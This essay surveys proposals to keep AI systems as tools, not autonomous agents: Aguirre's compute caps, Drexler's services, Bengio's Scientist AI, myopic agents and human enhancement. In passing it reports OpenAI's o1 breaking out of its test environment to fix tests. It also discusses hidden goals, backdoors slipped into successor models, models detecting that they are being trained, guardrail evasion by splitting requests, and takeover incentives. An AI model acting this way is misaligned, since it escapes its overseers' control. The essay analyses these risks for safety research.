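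Language models are also partly evidence against Gwern's argument, since they gained much of their general knowledge by predicting text from fixed collections. But Gwern points out that a model trained to predict what people write also learns to imitate people pursuing goals, as GPT-3 did. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if developers run out of good human data, AI systems could generate new data to learn from by acting in simulations and the real world. If so, future gains in intelligence may depend more on agency than past ones did.

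### What the companies built

For a few years, chatbots roughly matched Karnofsky's forecast, answering questions and leaving any action to people. Then AI companies began turning them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to customer demand. It also argues that developers can't keep an AI passive just by wanting it to be, because training it to be effective makes it more driven. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix tests that were not working. An employer might praise a programmer for such persistence, but it is worrying in a system that someone is trying to contain.

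In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably finish alone has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from four minutes to an eight-hour day in about 28 months. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

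Businesses seem to hand over more work to Claude than individuals do. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that people on Claude's website worked together with the model in 52% of work uses, down from 57% a year earlier. Among businesses, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Gwern's economic argument predicts this difference, although businesses that connect Claude to their own software probably do so because they already have something to automate.

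Autonomy matters most in AI research, because agents that speed up this research may also bring superintelligence closer. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions the month before. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did not operate fully autonomously in any part of it.

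During one month, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company says it screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. If people had spent ten seconds on each of a billion decisions, it would have taken 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for about 17,000 full-time staff. People can't practically approve every step at this scale, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

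Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was still much weaker at choosing goals in engineering and research than at carrying out well-specified experiments. But Claude's judgment about what to do next was improving. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic compared Claude with its researchers at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

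This division of work has limited the gains so far. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code, but The Decoder reported that the real productivity gain was unclear and that human review had become the bottleneck. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By Gwern's argument, the pressure to remove people should be strongest under these conditions, because the human steps now slow everything else down. Anthropic warns that if AI took over the whole process of improving AI, rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

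The figures are good evidence that the market pushes towards autonomy, at least in software, but Anthropic sells agents, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* relies on the company's own models for the ratings behind the 26%. Agents are also unusually easy to use in software, because a computer can test a program in minutes and the programmer can usually undo a mistake.

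The figures don't show that useful AI has to be autonomous, because companies built what customers would pay for, and nobody has spent comparable sums on making purely advisory systems as good as possible. Karnofsky was wrong about what companies would choose to build, but his claim that a very capable tool is possible remains largely untested.

### Whether science and medicine need what the market wants

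A trading firm that pauses for human approval loses money within a fraction of a second, but if a drug takes eight years to develop, a month of human review adds only about 1% to that time. The slow trials that limit what AI can do for medicine also mean that keeping people in charge adds little delay. Some important scientific work, such as predicting protein structures with AlphaFold, doesn't need an agent.

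The harder problem is the volume of work to supervise. Amodei imagines millions of AI scientists, and people could not supervise everything they did, though people might not need to approve every step. If a human scientist spent half an hour on each proposed experiment, one person could review 16 a day, or about 4,000 a year, and ten thousand reviewers could handle 40 million. Laboratories might run out of space and equipment before they ran out of approved experiments. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has approved a thousand good experiments may not look closely at the next one. Gwern compares people who supervise capable machines to drivers who follow satellite navigation and gradually lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

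Laws can also keep people from using a profitable design. Airlines could save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but aviation rules require two. Manufacturers gave up chlorofluorocarbons, which were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, after governments agreed to phase them out to protect the ozone layer. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will remain. In 2012, Karnofsky responded to the argument that someone would build an agent to gain power. He thought the right response was security measures to stop such people, since anyone that reckless would be unlikely to bother with a theory of safe goals.

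The comparison with chlorofluorocarbons is only partly encouraging, because industry found substitutes that did most of the same jobs. Even leaving aside competition between states, a ban on powerful agents would be much easier to sustain if tools could deliver nearly the same cures. If tools were much worse, patients with fatal diseases would have good reason to oppose the ban.

Such a law would also have to deal with how easily a tool can become an agent. If programmers build a tool that only gives advice, as Karnofsky proposed, someone else can turn it into an agent by writing a short program that carries out the advice, reports the result to the tool and requests further advice. To permit powerful tools while forbidding agents, governments would have to control how people use the tools, or require developers to build tools that work badly as agents.

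## Tool AI under firm limits

A law that permitted powerful tools but restricted dangerous agents would need a way to tell them apart. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes distinguishing them by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he uses "AGI" to stand for these three properties. He argues that the worst dangers come from machines that are high in all three.

Many useful AI systems are strong in only one or two of three properties, which are expertise, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is an expert on protein structures, but it is narrow and does nothing until someone gives it a sequence. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could attempt almost any written task but was not an expert and needed a person to direct it. All of these systems can cause harm, but each is easier to contain because of what it lacks.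 A machine strong in all three properties could replace a scientist or a manager outright, and would be much harder to control.

Aguirre's tests for whether a system is strong are fairly easy to pass. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it performs tasks that its developers did not specifically train it for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. The more tests a system passes, the more requirements it must meet.

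| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on the risk, and may include a safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on major harm, plus safeguards such as a permanent kill switch |
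| Any system above a compute cap | Ban | Ban |

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In principle, a developer could get permission for a system with all three properties. The outright ban is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and covers only systems that use enormous amounts of compute.

The policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, "How to not build AGI", adds a measure that governments could adopt sooner. The developer of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had taken every precaution, and the other companies responsible for the system would share that liability. A developer could return to the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to prove fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. This would give companies a financial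 reason to build tools, which would partly offset the market demand for agents. It would do less to prevent extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks and wants regulation to do so instead.

### Limits on compute

Aguirre would cap the compute used to train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the cap would allow a training run about 50 times as large. He would also limit a running system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, very roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

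The speed cap would limit how many copies of a model could work together. By Aguirre's estimate, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, so about 33,000 copies would fit under the cap. Amodei's "country of geniuses", a million copies running at ten times human speed, would need 3 × 10²² FLOP per second, 300 times the limit, even if each copy needed no more compute than GPT-4.

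Governments can control chips more easily than software. Anyone can copy a program, but a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre proposes using secret cryptographic keys inside the chips to enforce limits. A regulator could license a certain amount of calculation, after which a chip would stop until it received a new licence. The regulator could also check a chip's location by sending it a query. If a signed reply came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip could be no more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Rival countries might not agree to such controls.

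Aguirre's accounting rules would keep developers from getting around the cap through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of another, usually larger, "teacher" model. The rules would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. A company could legally train three teachers with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, but a student that learned from all three would exceed the cap.

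A harder problem is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI, which also published that estimate, puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year in *Trends in AI* (2026). That leaves a fall of nearly nine-fold a year for other causes, such as better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins.

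If all of that came from needing less compute, Amodei's country would fit under the speed cap in less than three years. Aguirre cites an older finding that the compute needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and at that rate it would take about six years. He concedes that if the most capable systems improved as quickly as image recognition did, a compute limit would not be useful for long.

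Estimates of the fall in cost differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculates that posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell by only about half in a year. Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text while reasoning. But this is partly because customers chose models that reason for longer. A regulator needs to know the least compute that could produce a dangerous ability, and Roodman and Bye's measure comes closer to estimating that.

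None of these figures directly measures training compute. A cheap model may have been trained on the outputs of an expensive teacher model, whose compute would count towards the cheap model's total. Falling prices are therefore a clearer threat to the speed cap than to the training cap.

Aguirre responds that an international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, keeping the same abilities out of reach would require lowering the training cap to about 10²⁵ FLOP after five years. That is about half the compute used to train GPT-4, so the agency would have to police far more organisations than it did at the start. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain, but thinks they would buy valuable time.

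The cap may also have come too late for the largest models. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that leading models took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models grows five-fold a year, a pace that takes it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months. The trend suggests that some developers exceeded the cap in 2026, though it doesn't show that any particular model did.

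### Guarantees with numbers

When a tool acts without a person, Aguirre wants guaranteed limits on what it can do. Keep The Future Human defines a guarantee as a probability and "a reason to believe that number". Engineers in other safety-critical fields already have to supply both, for example when they estimate how long a part will run before it fails.

Suppose an AI system controls drug pumps in hospitals and makes a million decisions a year. Its developer promises that the chance of a fatal error is below one in a billion per decision, which means fewer than one fatal error per thousand years. Testing could hardly justify that promise. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n, so the developer would need about three billion tests without an error. Even then, the bound would hold only if future patients resembled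 those in the tests. A system that could recognise a test might also behave differently outside it.

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property whatever input it receives, including inputs nobody has tested. Aguirre says this works today for quite short programs and simple properties. It does not yet work for the behavior of a large neural network. He hopes AI will write proofs for much longer programs and eventually for AI systems themselves. The mathematical results of 2026 make that more plausible than it was when he wrote.

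Until then, developers could put a small, proven program around a large, unproven model. In the hospital, the small program could reject any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could prove that no larger dose ever reaches a patient, but not that the permitted dose is right for that patient. This gap matters more as the model becomes more capable. Engineers might prove that a machine stops when its operator presses a button, but it is much harder even to state mathematically that the machine will never talk the operator out of pressing it.

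### Services and specialists

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposes getting general ability from many AI systems instead of one. He calls the idea comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. When no existing service could do a job, other services would develop a new one under human guidance. People could then have everything they wanted from a general agent without building one. Agents would still exist, but Drexler says in a talk on the idea that they "are not central, they are products" (Effective Altruism, *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2018).

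Drexler argues against the fear of power-seeking machines by pointing out that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also allows a very intelligent system to have a small goal, such as translating one document. Such a system could have broad knowledge of the world and still have little use for power, because power would not help it complete the translation.

Drexler's plan is less cautious than that of Aguirre, who wants to do without superintelligence. Drexler proposes a safer form of it. He expects the services to reach a superintelligent level, including in AI research, so AI would help to improve AI ever faster. Together, the services would eventually exceed people at nearly every cognitive task.

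Combining bounded services might also produce a system without firm limits. A company could have separate services for market research, planning and purchasing. If a short program passed results from one to the next in a repeating loop, the combined system would pursue profit continuously, although none of the services had that goal. Drexler replies that a group of agents need not behave like a single agent. People can make services compete and check each other's work, and he thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. But he acknowledges that researchers need to learn more about when agent-like behaviour would emerge from combined services, and that the services could make a dangerous AGI agent easier to develop.

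Regulators could partly solve this problem by testing the whole arrangement as well as its parts. Aguirre's speed cap already applies to connected networks and software as one system. He would allow a combined system to be both general and highly capable if people could strictly control it and none of its opaque components came close to AGI. These conditions rule out the profit machine if it runs without supervision, but a regulator would have to know that someone had connected the parts.

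Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wants to limit advanced systems to particular fields. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a team to build them with "real restrictions on autonomy". His main example is MAI-DxO, a system for medical diagnosis. By Microsoft's figures, it scored 85% on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors scored about 20% at best. Diagnosis suits a tool well because a doctor can order a test before acting on the system's suggestion.

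A machine that excels only at medicine is not a superintelligence in the usual sense, and it could fit within Aguirre's limits. But Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion to help them learn, act and be productive, which sounds like a general assistant. Even the medical system, MAI-DxO, may be less narrow than it looks. Suleyman calls it an "orchestrator", meaning software that coordinates other models, and a general model is still general when people ask it only medical questions.

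Microsoft said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). Suleyman admits that companies with less safe designs might move faster. He has continued to warn about those designs, including in September 2026 (Euronews, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*, 2026). Medicine remains a stated goal, and in October the company published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

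### Finding an antibiotic with tools

Suppose a research team chooses a bacterium that resists existing antibiotics and decides what a drug against it has to do, such as work as a pill. The team tests a few thousand chemicals to see which stop the bacterium from growing, and trains a narrow model on the results. The model then scores 100 million untested molecules. A second narrow model predicts which of the top-scoring molecules would poison human cells, and a third suggests ways to make the rest. A general language model, with no access to laboratory equipment, searches the literature and flags one candidate as similar to a drug that failed years ago. The scientists choose 200 molecules to make and test, then use the results to improve the first model for another round.

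By Aguirre's tests, none of the narrow models is strong in anything but intelligence. The language model is strong in generality, and also in intelligence if it is an expert in enough subjects, so it would need a safety case and audits before release. Aguirre would be stricter with some narrow systems, such as one that is an expert on viruses. The model that predicts poisons might deserve the same treatment, because someone could use it to find them.

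Keeping people in charge would take somewhat longer. If the search takes ten rounds, each with two weeks of laboratory work and one week of human deliberation, it lasts 30 weeks. An autonomous agent that made each decision immediately would finish in 20 weeks, but the ten weeks saved would be short compared with years of clinical trials.

A more serious limit is the number of scientists available to run searches. Autonomous agents might also change the method. If the drugs kept failing because the bacterium hides inside human cells, the narrow models would go on scoring molecules, and a person would have to think of a different experiment, perhaps by asking the language model a good question. An agent might think of it unprompted. Tools should therefore do best where scientists already know what to look for, and may do much worse on ageing, where researchers still lack a reliable way to measure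 success.

### How the agents of 2026 do on Aguirre's test

The leading agents of 2026 already appear strong in all three properties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a system that can research a subject online, analyse scientific data, build and test a website, and install software and fix problems that appear on screen. That meets Aguirre's test for autonomy. Astra also meets his test for generality, since he says the much weaker GPT-4 does.

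Intelligence is more open to dispute. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index began and that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

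These results show that today's agents fall short of what Aguirre calls full AGI, which would match or beat top experts at essentially every cognitive task. His test for strong intelligence is much easier because it requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks, not all of them. Aguirre lists o3, an earlier OpenAI model, among the systems that pass. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than o3, so if o3 passes this test, they do too, and they pass all three tests.

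Under Aguirre's rules, the developers of these agents would have needed official approval before training them, as well as a safety case that guaranteed a limit on major harm. Nobody yet knows how to prove such a guarantee for models this large. Any agent that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train would be illegal. In early 2025 the proposal mainly concerned systems that nobody had built, but by late 2026 it would mean restricting or withdrawing products that people use every day. Aguirre warned that rolling back a system after it has spread is exceedingly difficult. His view that tools are probably manageable applied to systems about as powerful as the best of early 2025.

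Developers could try to keep the models' knowledge and remove their autonomy. But Aguirre's test covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous, and a short program can make most general models autonomous. A strict reading of the test would therefore exclude most of the expert but passive "oracles" that he hopes to keep. More of them could be allowed if companies kept the models on their own computers and required a person to approve each new stage of work. Outsiders could not then easily turn a model into an agent, but the company still could, so inspectors would have to monitor the company. Alternatively, developers could train a model from the start to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

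## AI that explains and predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) calls it Scientist AI. A user would give it a question and a possible answer, and it would return the probability that the answer is true. It would have no goals of its own that could bias this estimate. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

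Researchers use the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, and Karnofsky's tool was close to one. Much of the earlier work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence that had already been built while still getting answers from it. Bengio's team instead wants to train a system that never develops preferences.

Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and a drive towards goals. They argue that a machine needs all three to escape human control. They would remove the goals and limit the actions to giving probabilities, but they would not limit intelligence. Scientist AI could therefore exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, which would make it a superintelligence as defined here. Like Drexler's services, it is partly a proposal for a safer superintelligence, though a less capable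 version could fall short of that definition.

### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two main parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what. A theory gets more weight if it makes the observed data likely and if it is short. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The second part, the inference engine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights:

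P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories, and P(theory | data) is proportional to P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits).

Suppose doctors ask whether doubling the dose of a drug will cause serious liver damage. Under theory A, the body clears the drug between doses and the risk is 1%. Under theory B, the drug builds up in the liver and the risk is 40%. Both theories fit the patient records equally well, but B takes one more bit to state, so it gets half the weight of A, which makes the weights one third and two thirds. The weighted average risk is ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 40% = 14%.

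A system that picked the better theory would report 1%. Ordinary training allows this, because a network that assigns all its probability to one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that spreads it among them. If the doctors reject any treatment with a risk above 5%, only the averaging system would prevent the double dose. Bengio and his co-authors want the same protection when instructions are vague, because an action that looks harmless under one plausible reading of a safety rule may be disastrous under another.

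Averaging helps only with theories the system has found. If the world model never generated theory B, Scientist AI would report 1% too. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which would require visiting every spot to be sure of having found every peak. They would start by giving the system all the theories human scientists have already proposed. That should help with a familiar type of drug, but less with a new technology whose dangers nobody has thought of.

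Nobody can compute the average over every possible theory of the world, so a neural network would learn to approximate it, partly by practising on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Go shows why this might work. Its rules fit on a page of code, and although playing well takes a large network, the network can practise on as many games as its developers have the compute to generate. More compute should bring the network closer to the correct average. In current systems, by contrast, Bengio and his co-authors see evidence that more compute makes deception more likely. However, the world model would have to discover the rules of the world, whereas the rules of Go are already known. As of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialised fields.

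### Keeping goals out

People's writing contains ambition, flattery and lies, and a model trained to continue it may learn to imitate them. LawZero would therefore relabel the text before training. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become a record that a certain website made that claim on a certain date. The model would judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat. LawZero would label only measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts. Users could then ask the model what is true, instead of getting a prediction of what someone would say.

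The other precaution, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is to avoid rewarding the model for what happens after it makes a prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then, playing for Brazil, deliberately loses so that he will be right. A model rewarded for how events turned out could likewise learn to make its predictions come true. LawZero would therefore train the model only on a fixed set of past data, and would never choose between versions according to what happened when people used them. The rule would be expensive for a company to follow because it forbids training the model on users' approval, one of the main ways developers make chatbots pleasant to use.

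Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that such training would rarely produce a dangerous model by accident. Their main result is

chance of a dangerous model ≤ C × R.

If all possible models are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training begins. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C.

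They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together. If a disaster required 20 of them, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. One mistaken belief, such as that a whole class of chemicals is harmless, could produce all 20 at once, in which case multiplying the separate chances would greatly underestimate R.

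They expect C to be small because training never rewards the model for steering events. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than proving one. Anyone who fears that training creates hidden goals in ways we don't understand can accept the proof and still reject that assumption.

Users would also need a way to tell whether to trust an answer, which was Yudkowsky's worry about the cancer protein. Scientist AI could list its reasons as statements, each with a probability, and users could ask for more detail about any of them. But its network would still rely partly on quick approximations that are hard to put into words, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without working through the equations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have beliefs that never appear in its stated reasons.

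### Science, guardrails and safety research

In scientific work, Scientist AI would propose theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. In the liver example, they could give the drug to animals for a week and check whether it builds up. Suppose the chance of a build-up is 80% if theory B is true and 10% if theory A is. If the drug did not build up, theory B's weight would fall from a third to a tenth, and the estimated risk to patients would fall from 14% to 4.9%, just under the doctors' limit. If the drug did build up, the estimated risk would rise to about 32%. On average, the experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right from 0.92 bits to 0.55, and the system could rank other possible experiments by the same measure.

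Scientist AI might supply what the narrow models in the antibiotic search lacked. If the drugs kept failing, it could suggest an explanation and a way to test it. It could therefore provide much of what Amodei wants from a virtual biologist without controlling a laboratory. The experiments and clinical trials would take as long as before.

The second use is as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. Scientist AI could check its own answers in the same way. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Scientist AI puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm and compares this with the risk of giving no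 answer. The software then withholds the 55% figure from the user.

The guardrail's threshold would have to be extremely low for agents working in large numbers. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in a month. If each decision carried a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm and the guardrail allowed them all, we should expect about a thousand serious harms a month. Preventing nearly all of them would require reliably estimating risks well below one in a billion, and ordinary testing could not confirm those estimates, just as it could not confirm that the hospital drug pumps were safe.

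The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail mistakes for safe ones. That could double the cost of running the agent. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so about six months of progress would offset the increase. A developer who expected to lose a race by three months might still leave the guardrail out.

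The third use is to help researchers learn whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. An agent with hidden goals might slip a back door into its successor's code. A system without goals would have no motive to do that, so researchers could trust its advice more. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. They therefore leave open the possibility that Scientist AI would be a step towards superintelligent agents rather than a permanent alternative.

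### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had money and a detailed theory by the end of 2026, but few experimental results. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI at scale. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026).

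A notable experiment on LawZero's list of publications tested existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could tell easily, often with perfect accuracy, and some could also learn to tell masking from noise. Since developers sometimes use masking during training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently. The finding is relevant to AI safety in general, but it does not show that Scientist AI works.

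LawZero has not yet published a test of Scientist AI itself. In its 2026 safety argument, LawZero lists what relabelling the data must achieve but does not give a complete method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to check the argument's assumptions. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

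That first guardrail may not be a full Scientist AI. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model first and train a new system from scratch later. An adapted model could be useful, but the 2026 safety argument would not cover it. That argument assumes a model trained only on relabelled data, and an adapted model would already have learned from ordinary human writing.

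### Four objections

Like any advisory tool, Scientist AI would become an agent if someone ran it in a loop with a short program that carried out its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could cause a loss of human control. They would use a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, backed by security measures and laws. Screening could stop ordinary customers, but a government that owned the system, or a thief who had copied all of it, could remove the screening. Bostrom's instrumental convergence applies again inside such a loop, because an honest predictor asked for the best way to make money might correctly answer that gaining power would help.

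LawZero is itself studying ways to let the system act, with its goals written in separate code that people can inspect. This seems safer than training an agent whose goals nobody can read. But the formal safety argument does not cover misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of collapsing if a trusted AI publishes 5%, but a 90% chance if it publishes 90%, because depositors would panic. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the AI gives, and an AI with a hidden goal could pick the one that served that goal. In 2025 Bengio's team proposed asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and having a second copy of the AI judge whether publishing the forecast would do harm. In their 2026 version, the AI predicts the effects of each possible forecast,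 and software then chooses among the accurate ones using rules that people have written and checked.

The 2026 answer is better for the bank, because a regulator needs to know what will happen after the announcement, not what would happen without it. But the people who write the rules, rather than the model, would then decide whether the bank's depositors saw 5% or 90%. That would give them a good deal of power over a bank, and more over an election.

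Choosing experiments is arguably a form of action, and Gwern's case for agents relies partly on how much faster a system learns when it can choose. Bengio and his co-authors reply that Scientist AI would rank experiments by what they are likely to teach, and that people could carry them out. But even a system with no desire for power could propose dangerous experiments, such as releasing a virus in a city to learn how it spreads. The guardrail would have to reject such proposals, as well as any experiment that worked by tampering with the instruments. The reply seems adequate if people review each experiment. But if proposals go straight to a robotic laboratory that runs thousands of tests a day, the system is choosing actions in the world even though it outputs only text and numbers.

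The fourth objection is that honest predictions would help a poisoner as much as a doctor. LawZero thinks its guardrail would resist some familiar tricks. For example, it would treat a command to ignore previous instructions only as evidence that someone had written those words. But an attacker could instead split a request for a toxin recipe into fifty innocent-looking questions. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the system to pursue a hidden plan but also prevents it from noticing the attacker's plan. The surrounding software could record each user's questions, though an attacker might get around that by using several accounts.

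### Agents that plan only a short way ahead

A developer who needs an agent could limit how far ahead it plans. Researchers call such a system myopic, and Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among the ways to make agents less dangerous. The idea is that seizing power usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, so an agent that cares only about the near future has little reason to try.

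Developers often train agents to maximise future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a reward loses half its value with each day of delay, and taking over a data centre would bring a thousand times the usual daily reward after 30 days. The takeover would be worth less than a millionth of an ordinary day's reward (1,000 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0000009). If the value fell by only 1% a day, the takeover would be worth about 740 times an ordinary day's reward.

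Three things weaken this protection. A fast machine might do great damage within a day. Training a model only on short-term rewards may not limit it to short-term goals, because it can pick up longer-term ones by imitating people. Customers also want agents that can handle longer tasks, as the growth from four-minute tasks to day-long ones shows.

Medicine could tolerate AI that plans only a short time ahead better than most businesses could. A team developing a drug over eight years could give an agent one day's work at a time and decide each morning what it should do next. People would control the long-term plan only as long as they made those decisions themselves. If the team asked another AI to write each day's instructions, the two systems together could pursue an eight-year plan, even though the first never planned more than a day ahead.

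## Making people more capable instead of machines

The designs so far all seek the benefits from machines while limiting the machines' abilities or goals. Another approach is to make people more capable. If millions of people could think as well as today's best scientists, they could do much of the research that Amodei expects from AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that this human intelligence amplification (HIA) would also weaken the motive for building AGI, because society would have less to gain from taking the risk.

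Used this way, enhancement would be a substitute for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want it mainly as preparation.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable, but that people are nowhere near solving it and can't reliably tell a working solution from a false one. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's companion website, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who fooled themselves about turning lead into gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone before it could be corrected.

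Advocates of making people more capable take some hope from Einstein that such people could solve AI alignment. He worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People somewhat more capable than Einstein might notice when they are rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would also start with ordinary human emotions and motives, whereas an AI able to solve alignment would first have to be aligned itself.

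The plan requires halting AI development first. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and say these researchers could not win a race against AI companies. They call enhancement the most promising of several options but very uncertain. The plan is also a route to superintelligence, since the researchers would be trying to work out how to build it safely.

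A small group of brilliant people might seize power. To reduce that risk, Yudkowsky and Soares would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. That may be easier than aligning a machine, but altruism is hard to verify in people too, especially before they have power.

### Choosing embryos

The most studied method is embryo selection. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can read the DNA of a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. If the couple implants the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the average gain in IQ over a random choice is roughly

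15 × √(R² / 2) × k.

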